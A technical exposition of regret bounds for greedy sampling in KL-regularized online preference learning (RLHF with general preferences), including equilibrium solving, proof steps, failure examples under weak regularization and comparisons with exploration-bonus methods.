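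In the example that motivated the enhancer, a learner that has never compared A with C settles on the wrong Bradley-Terry candidate and answers A 94% of the time. Under greedy sampling, the second response comes from the uniform reference policy and is C in a third of the rounds, so the learner compares A with C in nearly one round out of three. The two candidates fit the earlier data equally well, so the first such comparison decides between them. C wins it with probability 0.8, in which case the learner switches to the right candidate. The enhancer would have selected this comparison immediately, but greedy sampling makes it within a few rounds without computing any uncertainty.

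### Solving for the equilibrium

Line 4 requires solving the fixed-point equation for the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues solve it in their experiments by plain fixed-point iteration. They start from some policy and repeatedly replace it with the best reply to itself:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \propto \pi_{ref}(a)\,e^{\eta \hat P(a,\pi_k)}.$$

They report that this converged but do not prove that it must. Koriyama and Liang (2026) give a sufficient condition for convergence in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. Let $c$ be the largest error over all pairs when $\eta P(a,b)$ is approximated as well as possible by a sum of two terms, one depending only on $a$ and the other only on $b$. If $c < 1$, the iteration converges, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to the equilibrium by at most $c$. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the constant $\eta/2$ is always within $\eta/2$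 of $\eta P(a,b)$. Therefore $c \le \eta/2$, and the iteration converges whenever $\eta < 2$.

How much further the guarantee extends depends on how cyclic the preferences are. For the running cycle, $c = 0.3\eta$, so the guarantee covers $\eta$ up to 3.3. For the Bradley-Terry candidate with win rates 0.8, 0.8 and 0.94, $c$ is about $0.053\eta$, so it covers $\eta$ up to nearly 19. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) has a similar condition, which requires the penalty weight $1/\eta$ to exceed half the norm of the payoff matrix. For the cycle with a uniform reference policy and payoffs measured from 1/2, this allows $\eta$ up to about 3.8. Both conditions are a bit stricter than necessary, since the iteration near that equilibrium stops converging only at about $\eta = 5.8$.

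Beyond that point, plain iteration can fail to converge. With the 80-10-10 reference policy and $\eta = 10$, the equilibrium policy answers A about 47% of the time. Plain iteration from $\pi_{ref}$ gives A successive probabilities of 80%, 49%, 26%, 33%, 92% and 37%, and it never settles. Each policy overcorrects for the previous one, so near the equilibrium each step enlarges a small deviation by more than a third.

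Mirror descent cures this by moving only part of the way:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \propto \pi_k(a)^{1-s}\,\Big(\pi_{ref}(a)\,e^{\eta \hat P(a,\pi_k)}\Big)^{s}, \qquad 0 < s \le 1.$$

Setting $s = 1$ gives the plain iteration. With $s = 1/3$, each step in the example shrinks a small deviation by about a fifth. Koriyama and Liang prove that mirror descent with a suitable step size converges geometrically, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. Their step size depends on $c$, which is hard to compute exactly when there are many responses. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) also has a geometric rate, which holds for the last policy computed and doesn't require solving an inner optimization problem at each step. However, its analysis treats the policy as a table with one entry per response, and language models do not represent policies this way. Munos and colleagues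 prove a slower $1/T$ rate for a variant whose opponent is a mixture of the current and reference policies. As usual, the regret proof assumes the exact equilibrium is available.

### The likelihood-ratio bound

Let $\pi_P$ be the equilibrium for some candidate $P$. The fixed-point equation gives

$$\frac{\pi_P(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)} = \frac{e^{\eta P(a,\pi_P)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{ref}(b)\,e^{\eta P(b,\pi_P)}.$$

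A win probability lies between 0 and 1, so the numerator lies between 1 and $e^\eta$. $Z$ is an average of such numbers and lies in the same range. Therefore

$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi_P(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)} \le e^{\eta}.$$

This is the likelihood-ratio bound, so the equilibria of any two candidates are within a factor of $e^{2\eta}$ of each other. If $\pi_{ref}$ gives a response 1% of the time and $\eta = 1$, every candidate equilibrium gives it between 0.37% and 2.7% of the time. At $\eta = 10$ the factor $e^\eta$ is 22,026, so the bound hardly restricts the probabilities.

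Wu and colleagues think earlier work overlooked this property. Without the penalty, an optimal policy may put all its probability on one response, so the ratio between two such policies can be infinite, and data collected under one may contain no information about the other. The penalty ensures that the learner can get some information about every candidate policy from data collected under any one of them.

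### The gap as a KL divergence

Let $\pi_t^\dagger$ again be the strongest opponent to $\pi_t$ under the true preferences. The best-reply formula gives $\pi_t^\dagger(b) \propto \pi_{ref}(b)\,e^{-\eta P^*(\pi_t,b)}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the win probability,

$$P^*(\pi_t,b) = -\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_t^\dagger(b)}{\pi_{ref}(b)} + C,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $b$. Average this over an arbitrary opponent $\pi'$ and add the penalty that the opponent pays. The reference policy cancels, leaving

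$$P^*(\pi_t,\pi') + \frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{ref}) = \frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_t^\dagger) + C.$$

The left side is what the opponent wants to make small. Its minimum is $C$, at $\pi' = \pi_t^\dagger$. At $\pi' = \pi_t$ it exceeds the minimum by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_t^\dagger)/\eta$. But an opponent who copies $\pi_t$ holds the game to a value of exactly 1/2, and the gap is by definition the difference between 1/2 and the value against the strongest opponent. So

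$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t) = \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_t^\dagger).$$

Wang and colleagues prove this identity for every policy. For "always answer A" in the uniform cycle at $\eta = 10$, the strongest opponent answers A 4.7% of the time. The gap is then $-\log(0.047)/10$, which gives 0.305, the same value found earlier by a longer calculation.

This and the identity from the square-root proof split the whole prediction error on the matchup between $\pi_t$ and $\pi_t^\dagger$ into two KL divergences, one in each direction, each divided by $\eta$.

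### From the gap to the squared error

The fitted model correctly predicts that $\pi_t$ wins half its comparisons against a copy of itself, whatever the true preferences are. An opponent can therefore exploit the model's errors only by moving away from $\pi_t$. Moving away incurs a penalty, so the best distance to move is roughly proportional to the size of the errors. The opponent's gain is roughly that distance times the size of the errors, so it is quadratic in the errors.

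To make this precise, let $\Delta(b) = P^*(\pi_t,b) - \hat P_t(\pi_t,b)$ be the model's error about how $\pi_t$ does against response $b$. The equilibrium policy $\pi_t$ is also the strongest opponent to itself in the fitted game, so $\pi_t(b) \propto \pi_{ref}(b)\,e^{-\eta\hat P_t(\pi_t,b)}$. Both $\pi_t$ and $\pi_t^\dagger$ therefore reweight $\pi_{ref}$ by an exponential, one using the fitted preferences and the other the true ones. Connect them by the path

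$$\pi^{(s)}(b) \propto \pi_{ref}(b)\,\exp\big(-\eta\,[\hat P_t(\pi_t,b) + s\,\Delta(b)]\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

which starts at $\pi_t$ and ends at $\pi_t^\dagger$. Let $F(s)$ be the logarithm of the normalizing sum. Differentiating twice gives

$$F'(s) = -\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi^{(s)}}[\Delta], \qquad F''(s) = \eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^{(s)}}(\Delta),$$

and writing out the KL divergence between the endpoints gives $F(1)-F(0)-F'(0)$. By Taylor's theorem this equals $\frac12F''(s)$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1. Dividing by $\eta$,

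$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t) = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^{(s)}}(\Delta).$$

(With several prompts, each has its own $s$, and the gap is the average.) The square has now appeared, but the variance is under an unknown policy $\pi^{(s)}$. Every policy on the path reweights $\pi_{ref}$ using scores between 0 and 1, so the likelihood-ratio bound applies to it. A variance is at most the mean square, and replacing $\pi^{(s)}$ with $\pi_{ref}$ costs at most a factor of $e^\eta$. Finally, $\Delta(b)$ is an average over responses $a$ from $\pi_t$, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The result is

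$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t) \le \frac12\,\eta e^{\eta}\,S_t, \qquad S_t = \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_t,\;b\sim\pi_{ref}}\Big[\big(P^*(a,b)-\hat P_t(a,b)\big)^2\Big].$$

Wang and colleagues get the constant 2 instead of 1/2. They bound the KL divergence from below by a weighted squared distance between the two policies and then use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which loses a factor of four.

$S_t$ is the expected squared error on the kind of comparison the algorithm makes, between a response from $\pi_t$ and one from $\pi_{ref}$. This is why line 1 draws the second response from $\pi_{ref}$.

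The factor $e^\eta$ covers the worst case, so the bound can be very loose. With the wrong Bradley-Terry candidate and $\eta = 1$, the true gap is 0.021, while the bound is 0.17, or 0.67 with the constant 2. At $\eta = 10$, the gap is 0.251 and the bound is about 19,000.

The variance formula applies to the reference policy because that policy is the equilibrium of a model in which every comparison is a tie. In this case, $\Delta(b)$ is a win probability minus 1/2, so its variance is at most 1/4 and the gap of $\pi_{ref}$ is at most $\eta/8$. A learner that never trains therefore has regret of at most $\eta T/8$, which is a sensible baseline for other bounds.

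### What past comparisons guarantee

Next, the data have to control the squared error. Fix a candidate $P$ and write $P(y_i)$ for the probability it gives to the answer observed in round $i$. Let $\mathbb E_i$ average over everything random in that round, given the earlier rounds. The square root of the likelihood ratio satisfies

$$\mathbb E_i\sqrt{\frac{P(y_i)}{P^*(y_i)}} = \mathbb E_i\Big[\sqrt{PP^*}+\sqrt{(1-P)(1-P^*)}\Big] \le 1-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_i\big[(P-P^*)^2\big].$$

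The inequality holds because any two probabilities $p$ and $q$ satisfy $\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} \le 1-\frac12(p-q)^2$. It means that a wrong candidate tends to lose likelihood at a rate that depends on how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones for the comparisons made.

Since $1-z \le e^{-z}$, the product

$$M_n = \prod_{i\le n}\sqrt{\frac{P(y_i)}{P^*(y_i)}}\;\exp\Big(\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_i\big[(P-P^*)^2\big]\Big)$$

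starts at 1 and never increases in expectation. Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality that covers all rounds at once, then says that $M_n$ ever exceeds $N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/N$. Adding these failure probabilities over the $N$ candidates gives at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies in every round

$$\sum_{i<t}\mathbb E_i\big[(P-P^*)^2\big] \le 2\log\frac N\delta - \log\prod_{i<t}\frac{P(y_i)}{P^*(y_i)}.$$

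Now take $P = \hat P_t$. By realizability, $P^*$ is on the list, and $\hat P_t$ fits the observed answers at least as well as anything on the list. The last logarithm is therefore at least zero, and

$$\sum_{i<t}\mathbb E_i\big[(\hat P_t-P^*)^2\big] \le 2\log\frac N\delta.$$

For a million candidates and $\delta = 0.01$ the right side is 37, whether the learner has seen a hundred comparisons or a billion.

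The published versions have $\log(NT/\delta)$ or similar, because their proofs also sum failure probabilities over rounds. Wang and colleagues first bound the error on the observed pairs, then pass to expectations and get $6\log(2NT^3/\delta)$. Wu and colleagues' lemma for observed pairs has a constant of 1 where it should have 2, because the printed calculation drops the square root on the likelihood ratio. Neither this error nor the different logarithmic factors change the rate.

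### Adding up the rounds

$S_t$ concerns responses from the current policy $\pi_t$, while the data come from the past policies $\pi_i$. The likelihood-ratio bound converts one into the other. Since $\pi_t(a) \le e^{2\eta}\pi_i(a)$ for every response, and the second response comes from $\pi_{ref}$ in all rounds,

$$S_t \le e^{2\eta}\,\mathbb E_i\big[(\hat P_t-P^*)^2\big] \qquad\text{for every } i<t.$$

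This holds for each of the $t-1$ past rounds, so it also holds for their average. The sum over past rounds is at most $2\log(N/\delta)$, which gives

$$S_t \le \frac{2e^{2\eta}\log(N/\delta)}{t-1}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathrm{gap}(\pi_t) \le \frac{\eta e^{3\eta}\log(N/\delta)}{t-1}.$$

The first round uses $\pi_{ref}$ and costs at most $\eta/8$. The sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ over the remaining rounds is at most $1+\log T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

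$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le \frac\eta8 + \eta e^{3\eta}\,(1+\log T)\,\log\frac N\delta.$$

This is the theorem of Wang and colleagues, apart from constants and the T inside the second logarithm. The proof bounds the gap in every round, so the learner can stop at any time and keep its latest policy, without the validation set that the batched theorem needed.

For a million candidates, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 1$, the gap in round $t$ is at most $370/(t-1)$. It is guaranteed to be below 0.1 after 3,700 comparisons, while the batched theorem required 8 billion for a list of the same size. This comparison makes the new bound look better than it is, because at $\eta = 1$ the untrained reference policy already has a gap of at most 0.125. Without any training, regret is therefore at most $\eta T/8$, and the new regret bound drops below that only after about 34,000 rounds. After a million rounds,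 it is below $\eta T/8$ only if $\eta$ is less than about 2.

A large part of the exponent comes from the method of proof. For example, $P(a,\pi_P)$ averages 1/2 when $a$ is drawn from $\pi_P$, so Jensen's inequality gives $Z \le e^{\eta/2}$. Every candidate equilibrium therefore gives each response at least $e^{-\eta/2}$ times its probability under $\pi_{ref}$. This reduces the factor for changing policies from $e^{2\eta}$ to $e^{1.5\eta}$. The next section discusses the harder question of whether some exponential factor is unavoidable.

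### With and without the eluder dimension

Unlike the bound above, the original theorem of Wu and colleagues depends on the eluder dimension. Their main text states it as $O(e^\eta\,d\log(NT/\delta))$. They say that this statement focuses on the growth in $T$, and the proof in their appendix ends with a much larger factor, of order $\eta e^{3\eta}+\eta^3e^{9\eta}$. Most of this factor comes from the step where they separately bound how differently a response does against $\pi_t^\dagger$ and against $\pi_t$. They do this by comparing the normalizing sums of the two policies, which introduces a factor of $e^{4\eta}$ before squaring.

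Wang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound with $d$. The proof starts from the same inequality, $\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t) \le 2\eta e^\eta S_t$, but bounds the error on each comparison by the uncertainty $U_t$ from the previous section, times a logarithmic factor. Because the round-$t$ comparison comes from the same two policies that appear in $S_t$, the proof needs no change of policy, the factor $e^{2\eta}$ disappears, and the squared uncertainties add up to at most $d$, apart from a term of order $\log(1/\delta)$.

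| Bound, to be multiplied by $\log(NT/\delta)$ | $\eta=0.1$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, $(\eta e^{3\eta}+\eta^3e^{9\eta})\,d$ | $0.14\,d$ | $8{,}100\,d$ | $1.4\times10^{13}\,d$ |
| Wang and colleagues, with $d$: $\eta e^{\eta}\,d$ | $0.11\,d$ | $2.7\,d$ | $60\,d$ |
| Wang and colleagues, without $d$: $\eta e^{3\eta}\log T$ | $0.13\log T$ | $20\log T$ | $24{,}000\log T$ |

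The second row improves on the first at every $\eta$. Whether the second or the third is better depends on which is larger, $d$ or $e^{2\eta}\log T$. For the ten-feature linear model after a million comparisons, the bound on $d$ was 230 and $\log T$ is 13.8. Ignoring constants, the version without $d$ is therefore better for $\eta$ below about 1.4.

In a linear model, both $d$ and $\log N$ grow like $\log T$, so all three bounds are of order $(\log T)^2$ rather than strictly logarithmic. This is still far below $\sqrt T$ for large $T$.

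$d$ can vanish from the bound without any change to the algorithm because a response that the policies rarely produce is slow to learn about, but under strong regularization it also has little effect on the gap. In the earlier example, each of a thousand candidates has its own special response that beats all the others with probability 0.8, and $d$ is close to a thousand. If $\pi_{ref}$ is uniform over the thousand responses and $\eta = 1$, even the true equilibrium gives the special response a probability of only 0.13%, and a learner that never finds it has a gap of about 0.00005.

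This is no longer true at $\eta = 30$, where the equilibrium gives the special response 89% of the time and a learner that stays at $\pi_{ref}$ has a gap of 0.073. The factor $e^{3\eta}$ in the bound allows for such cases, though it is far larger than this example requires.

### The Bradley-Terry version

The same proof is shorter when rewards exist. The learner fits a reward function $\hat R_t$ and plays its optimal policy $\pi_t$. Wang and colleagues show that this policy's shortfall in reward minus penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi^*)/\eta$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the true rewards. The Taylor argument turns this into $\eta/2$ times the variance of the reward error. For rewards between 0 and 1, converting errors in probability into errors in reward differences introduces a constant factor of at most $4e^2 \approx 30$ in the squared error.

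The regret is then of order $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T\log(NT/\delta)$, where $N$ now counts candidate reward functions. The bound from Wu and colleagues has the same dependence on $\eta$, with $d$ in place of $\log T$. Zhao and colleagues had already obtained a logarithmic rate with rewards by using optimism, so the new finding under Bradley-Terry was that greedy sampling is enough to achieve one.

Removing the assumption of rewards leaves the bound's dependence on T and N unchanged and adds one factor of $e^\eta$ to the version without $d$. With rewards, the proof relates one response to past data, which contributes a factor of $e^{2\eta}$. In the preference game, it does this for the main policy's response and also replaces the opponent's response with one from $\pi_{ref}$, which contributes another $e^\eta$. The two regrets measure different things, so the bounds are comparable only in form.

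Both versions rely on the KL penalty. For other regularizers, Lee and colleagues prove that greedy sampling has regret of order $(\log T)^2$ when the second response comes from a fixed policy chosen to cover all the features.

### The simulation

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling on a small artificial problem. Each prompt is a random list of five numbers between 0 and 1, and there are six fixed responses of the same form. A random $5\times5\times5$ array of numbers turns a prompt and two responses into a score for each response, and a response wins with probability equal to its score divided by the sum of the two scores. The learner must estimate the array. The regularization parameter is $\eta = 1$, and the curves average five runs.

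The two comparison algorithms are meant to represent two levels of optimism. They replace the enhancer with the tournament of Ye and colleagues, using the best of one or three draws from the greedy policy as the second response. All the regret curves have nearly the same shape, and greedy sampling ends with slightly higher regret than both alternatives. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the worse constant in their bound. The Bradley-Terry experiment, where the optimistic bonus has a closed form, gave the same result.

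These results show that greedy sampling works on an easy problem, but they are weak evidence about exploration. A tournament with one entrant is another draw from the greedy policy, so that baseline isn't optimistic. Its slightly lower regret suggests that part of the difference is due to the policy that generates the second response, not to optimism. The problem is easy because most win probabilities are probably close to 0.5, since each score is a sum of 125 products of nonnegative numbers. If they deviate from 0.5 by about 0.05, the variance formula gives even the untrained reference policy a gap of only about 0.001.

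Wu and colleagues also ran greedy sampling with $\eta = 2$ and $\eta = 3$, and report that it converged in both cases. At $\eta = 3$ the factor in their appendix is about $10^{13}$, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a run of that length.

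## When greedy sampling fails: weak regularization

The main regret bound for greedy sampling contains the factor $e^{3\eta}$, which is about 8,000 at $\eta=3$ and $10^{13}$ at $\eta=10$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof would remove the exponential factor. Some exponential factor is necessary, because under weak regularization greedy sampling can stay at the reference policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $\eta$. In the examples below, this number grows more slowly than $e^{3\eta}$.

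### A good response that the reference policy rarely gives

This example is an original calculation, not a published result. One prompt has two possible responses, G and M, and G always beats M. The reference policy gives G with probability $p = e^{-\eta/4}$. The learner has two candidate models, the true one and one in which every comparison is a tie.

Under the true model, G's chance of beating any given policy is exactly 1/2 higher than M's. The equilibrium therefore multiplies the odds of G by $e^{\eta/2}$, from about $e^{-\eta/4}$ to about $e^{\eta/4}$. At $\eta = 40$, the reference policy gives G about once in 22,000 responses, and the equilibrium gives M about once in 22,000. The gap formula from the first section gives

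$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_{ref}) = \frac12+\frac1\eta\log\Big(p\,e^{-\eta p/2}+(1-p)\,e^{-\eta(1+p)/2}\Big)\;\approx\;\frac12+\frac1\eta\log p \;=\; \frac14.$$

Greedy sampling starts at $\pi_{ref}$ and also draws its second response from $\pi_{ref}$, so nearly every early comparison is M against M. Both candidates give M a 50% chance against itself, so these comparisons can't distinguish them, and maximum-likelihood fitting may return either one. If it returns the rival, the next policy is the rival's equilibrium, which is $\pi_{ref}$ again.

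This continues until the learner compares G with M. That happens with probability $2p(1-p)$ in each round, so it takes about $e^{\eta/4}/2$ rounds on average. G wins the comparison, an outcome that has probability 1 under the true model and 1/2 under the rival. The learner then switches to the true model and has no further regret.

| $\eta$ | Probability of G under $\pi_{ref}$ | Average rounds until a mixed pair | Regret by then |
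|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.67% | 75 | 18 |
| 40 | 0.0045% | 11,000 | 2,750 |
| 80 | 0.0000002% | 243 million | 61 million |

Until a mixed pair arrives, the learner performs exactly as well as one that never trains. The simulations by Wu and colleagues could not have shown this problem because they went no higher than $\eta=3$, where $p$ is 47% and about half of the comparisons are mixed pairs.

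A learner that looks for disagreement between the two candidates needs one round. The candidates differ only on G against M. The main policy nearly always answers M, so the enhancer from the square-root algorithm answers G, and at $\eta=40$ the first comparison is a mixed pair with probability 99.995%. The exponential delay therefore comes from greedy sampling, not from the learning problem.

The example depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. If it always chose the candidate whose equilibrium is further from $\pi_{ref}$, it would answer G from the second round on and identify the true model almost immediately. If the rival were true instead, this choice would add only about 0.5 to the expected regret, because G would lose half of its comparisons with M, and a single loss rules out the model in which G always wins. But such a rule is a form of optimism. The regret theorem for greedy sampling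 covers every tie-breaking rule, so its bound must hold even for bad ones. A neural preference model may well behave like a bad one. If it starts out predicting ties and its predictions for a pair always add up to 1, comparing M with itself produces no gradient, so the model doesn't change.

### How large the factor has to be

Making G even rarer gives a worse example. With $p = e^{-\eta/2}$, the gap of $\pi_{ref}$ falls to about $\log 2/\eta$, but the wait grows to $e^{\eta/2}/2$ rounds, so the total regret is about $0.35\,e^{\eta/2}/\eta$. At $\eta=40$, that is 4.2 million over 243 million rounds. Reducing $p$ further increases the regret only a little, because the equilibrium itself then seldom gives G and the learner loses little by missing it.

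So a bound for greedy sampling that holds for every reference policy needs a factor that grows roughly like $e^{\eta/2}$. The second upper bound by Wang and colleagues has the factor $e^{\eta}$ times the eluder dimension $d$, which is about $\log T$ with these two candidates. For short lists like this one, the correct exponent is therefore between $\eta/2$ and $\eta$. The range is wider for large and complicated lists, because the bound without $d$ has the factor $e^{3\eta}$.

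In these examples the reference policy changes with $\eta$. A fixed reference policy limits the regret that weak regularization can cause. If $\pi_{ref}$ gives G 1% of the time, a mixed pair arrives after about 50 rounds on average, and the expected regret before that is at most about 25, however weak the regularization is. The exponential factor appears because the theorem assumes nothing about how often $\pi_{ref}$ gives good responses. For a real model, that frequency probably matters more than $\eta$.

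Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, explain the same kind of trap for bandits without regularization. They prove that a greedy learner with a finite list of candidate reward functions can have linear regret exactly when the true function has a "decoy" on the list. A decoy is a candidate that correctly predicts the reward of the action it ranks highest, even though that action is not the best one. Once the learner plays that action, all new data agree with the decoy, and with positive but possibly very small probability the learner never switches to another action.

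The all-ties model is nearly a decoy. Its equilibrium is $\pi_{ref}$, which almost always compares M with M, and the model predicts those comparisons correctly. Unlike with a true decoy, the trap eventually ends, because the KL penalty keeps the policy sampling G with probability $p$. However, this can take longer than any realistic training run.

Slivkins and colleagues also show that greedy learning succeeds in linear contextual bandits if the contexts are diverse enough, which is encouraging for language models. Suppose that for one prompt in a hundred, $\pi_{ref}$ gives G 10% of the time, and that the rival model predicts ties for this prompt too. At $\eta=40$, the average wait for a mixed pair falls from 11,000 rounds to about 530. The learner can then use what it learns on the easy prompt to settle the hard ones, but only if the candidate models link the prompts in this way.

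### The published result for INPO

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved the first result of this kind for RLHF in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, assuming that preferences come from rewards. They studied online DPO. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the online version draws both responses from the current policy. They show that with only two responses and $\eta$ above about 11.5, there is a reference policy for which online DPO is likely to fail for a long time. With constant probability, every policy it produces in the first $\frac12e^{\eta/8}$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value of reward minus penalty. They note that the same holds for DPO with large batches and for DPO on a fixed dataset. The failure requires a good response that $\pi_{ref}$ rarely gives and a penalty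 weak enough that the best policy gives it often, so it can happen even without cyclic preferences.

Nan and colleagues prove the counterpart for general preferences. Their result concerns INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization), a method by Zhang and colleagues. In each round, INPO does the following:

1. It draws $n$ pairs of responses, both from the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. It asks which response in each pair is better.
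3. It fits the next policy to the answers with a squared loss, whose ideal solution is one step of mirror descent on the true preference game.

INPO does not fit a preference model or solve for an equilibrium, so it is much easier to run on a language model than greedy sampling.

The counterexample has three responses. X always beats Y, Y always beats Z, and X ties with Z, so no reward scores fit these preferences. The reference policy returns X and Z with probability $e^{-\eta/4}$ each and returns Y otherwise. As long as every sampled response is Y, the squared loss is the same for every policy. The next policy may then be $\pi_{ref}$ again, and the proof assumes that it is.

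A round of $n$ pairs contains $2n$ responses, so it includes an X or a Z with probability at most $4n\,e^{-\eta/4}$. Adding this up over rounds $0$ to $T$ gives the proposition. If

$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{\eta/4},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap never falls below a positive constant, and the regret is linear in $T$. At $\eta=40$, for example, INPO is still at $\pi_{ref}$ after 550 comparisons with probability at least 90%.

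The proof's lower bound on the gap shrinks as $\eta$ grows, which makes the result look weaker than it is. Applying the gap formula directly to this example gives a gap of about 1/4 for $\pi_{ref}$, as in the two-response case.

Unlike Xie and colleagues, Nan and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that INPO fails only because its list of policies lacks the ones it needs. They therefore build a list that contains $\pi_{ref}$, the equilibrium, and the exact mirror-descent steps from $\pi_{ref}$ towards the equilibrium. INPO still doesn't find the good policies in this list, because it never receives an informative comparison.

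The proposition covers INPO but not greedy sampling, which fits a preference model and takes its second response from $\pi_{ref}$. The different sampling rule wouldn't help in this example, though, because INPO's current policy is $\pi_{ref}$ while it is stuck, so both algorithms draw their pairs from the same distribution. If the list for greedy sampling contained the true model and the all-ties model, greedy sampling could get stuck here too, for about $e^{\eta/4}/4$ rounds. The proposition also doesn't apply to algorithms that choose the second response for its uncertainty.

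### How small $\eta$ has to be for the greedy bound

The examples concern the worst that can happen. A separate matter is when the theorem promises anything at all. The gap of a fitted equilibrium never exceeds 1, so a regret bound above $T$ is empty. Take a million rounds, a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, and set the hidden constant to 1. The bound without $d$ is then

$$\eta e^{3\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta} \;\approx\; \eta e^{3\eta}\times 13.8\times 30.6 \;\approx\; 423\,\eta e^{3\eta},$$

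which is below a million only for $\eta$ up to about 2.3. The version with the eluder dimension lasts a little longer. For the ten-feature linear model, with $d$ at most 230, it stays below $T$ for $\eta$ up to about 3.6.

More data barely changes these limits, because the bound is exponential in $\eta$. At $\eta=10$, the version of the bound without $d$ falls below $T$ only after about $2.4\times10^{17}$ comparisons.

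Language-model training uses much larger values of $\eta$. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KL weights between 0.000625 and 0.0025, or $\eta$ between 400 and 1,600. At $\eta=400$, the factor $e^{3\eta}$ has 522 digits. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared three KL weights for its own method and got the best final results at 0.03, or $\eta \approx 33$. Larger weights held the updates back, and smaller ones tended to make the gains less stable. The $\eta$ values from the two papers may not be on the same scale, since a reward can have a wider range than a win probability, but both are far too large for the greedy bound to be informative.

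Training can still work in practice. INPO improved the Llama model at $\eta=400$. In the worst-case example at this $\eta$, the useful responses have probability $e^{-100}$ under the reference policy. A specific 100-token response has about that probability if the model gives each token a typical probability of 37%. But a learner that generalizes can learn from any response that is good in the same way, such as another correct proof or polite refusal, and a decent reference model produces those far more often. The theorem doesn't account for this because its assumptions don't include it.

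### When an exploration bonus gives the better bound

Wang and colleagues also analyze an algorithm that explores explicitly with an uncertainty bonus. For general preferences, its regret is at most of order

$$\min\big\{\eta d,\ \sqrt{dT}\big\}$$

up to logarithmic factors, without an exponential in $\eta$. The greedy bound has $\eta e^{3\eta}\log T$ in place of $\eta d$. Greedy sampling therefore has the better logarithmic bound when

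$$e^{3\eta}\log T \lesssim d.$$

With a million rounds and constants set to 1, this holds for the ten-feature linear model when $\eta$ is below about 0.9. For the earlier list of a thousand candidates with one special response each, where $d$ is close to a thousand, the limit is about 1.4. Increasing $d$ to one million raises the limit only to 3.7, because it grows with a third of the logarithm of $d$.

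The bonus bound has a second transition at a much larger value, $\eta=\sqrt{T/d}$, above which the term $\sqrt{dT}$ is smaller. For the ten-feature model and a million rounds, the transition is at about $\eta=66$. At $\eta=400$, the logarithmic bound becomes better only after about 37 million rounds. For the KL weights that Nan and colleagues used, the old square-root rate is therefore the better guarantee for a run of ordinary length.

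The comparisons above use upper bounds, but an algorithm's actual regret can be far below its bound, so measured regret is worth looking at too. In the two-response example at $\eta=20$, greedy sampling's total regret is about 18, while $\eta e^{3\eta}$ is about $2\times10^{27}$.

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with a bonus algorithm by Zhao and colleagues in a small simulation. It has three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, and the learner observes a noisy reward for one action instead of a comparison. They ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds, with ten random seeds, at ten values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate $\eta$, and the bonus algorithm had lower regret at large $\eta$. Their explanation is that the greedy policy becomes more concentrated as the penalty weakens, so it can stay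 on a bad action. They don't state the value of $\eta$ at which the order changes.

The simulation supports the predicted pattern but not the predicted threshold. With reward feedback, greedy sampling has the better bound when $e^{2\eta}\log T \lesssim d$. Nine context-action pairs limit $d$ to about 62 over 5,000 rounds (with $\lambda=1$), which puts the threshold at about $\eta=1$. But greedy sampling kept its advantage at moderate values of $\eta$, and $\eta=1$ is only the second-lowest value in the sweep, so the bounds seem to favor the bonus at too low an $\eta$.

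The result may not carry over to comparisons, for two reasons. First, greedy sampling in the simulation has no second response from $\pi_{ref}$ to help it explore, so with comparisons it might keep working at larger $\eta$. Second, the bonus in the simulation changes the policy whose regret counts, so at small $\eta$ the learner incurs regret from exploration it doesn't need. If an enhancer explores instead, its responses don't count towards the regret, and greedy sampling could lose much of its advantage at small $\eta$.

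## Regularizers other than KL divergence

The proofs of the logarithmic bound used the exponential formula for the best reply, which holds only for the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues show that any strongly convex penalty can give this fast rate, provided that preferences have a bilinear form and the learner has an exploring policy that covers all the features. The exploring policy matters most because it determines whether the regret still grows exponentially with $\eta$.

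### Strong convexity

Replace the KL divergence in the preference game with a general penalty $\psi$:

$$J(\pi,\pi') = P^*(\pi,\pi') - \frac1\eta\psi(\pi) + \frac1\eta\psi(\pi').$$

Swapping the players still turns $J$ into $1-J$, so the value of the game is still 1/2, and the gap and the regret keep their definitions. The penalty is $\alpha$-strongly convex if any two policies $p$ and $q$ and any $s$ between 0 and 1 satisfy

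$$\psi(sp+(1-s)q) \le s\,\psi(p)+(1-s)\,\psi(q)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,s(1-s)\,\|p-q\|_1^2.$$

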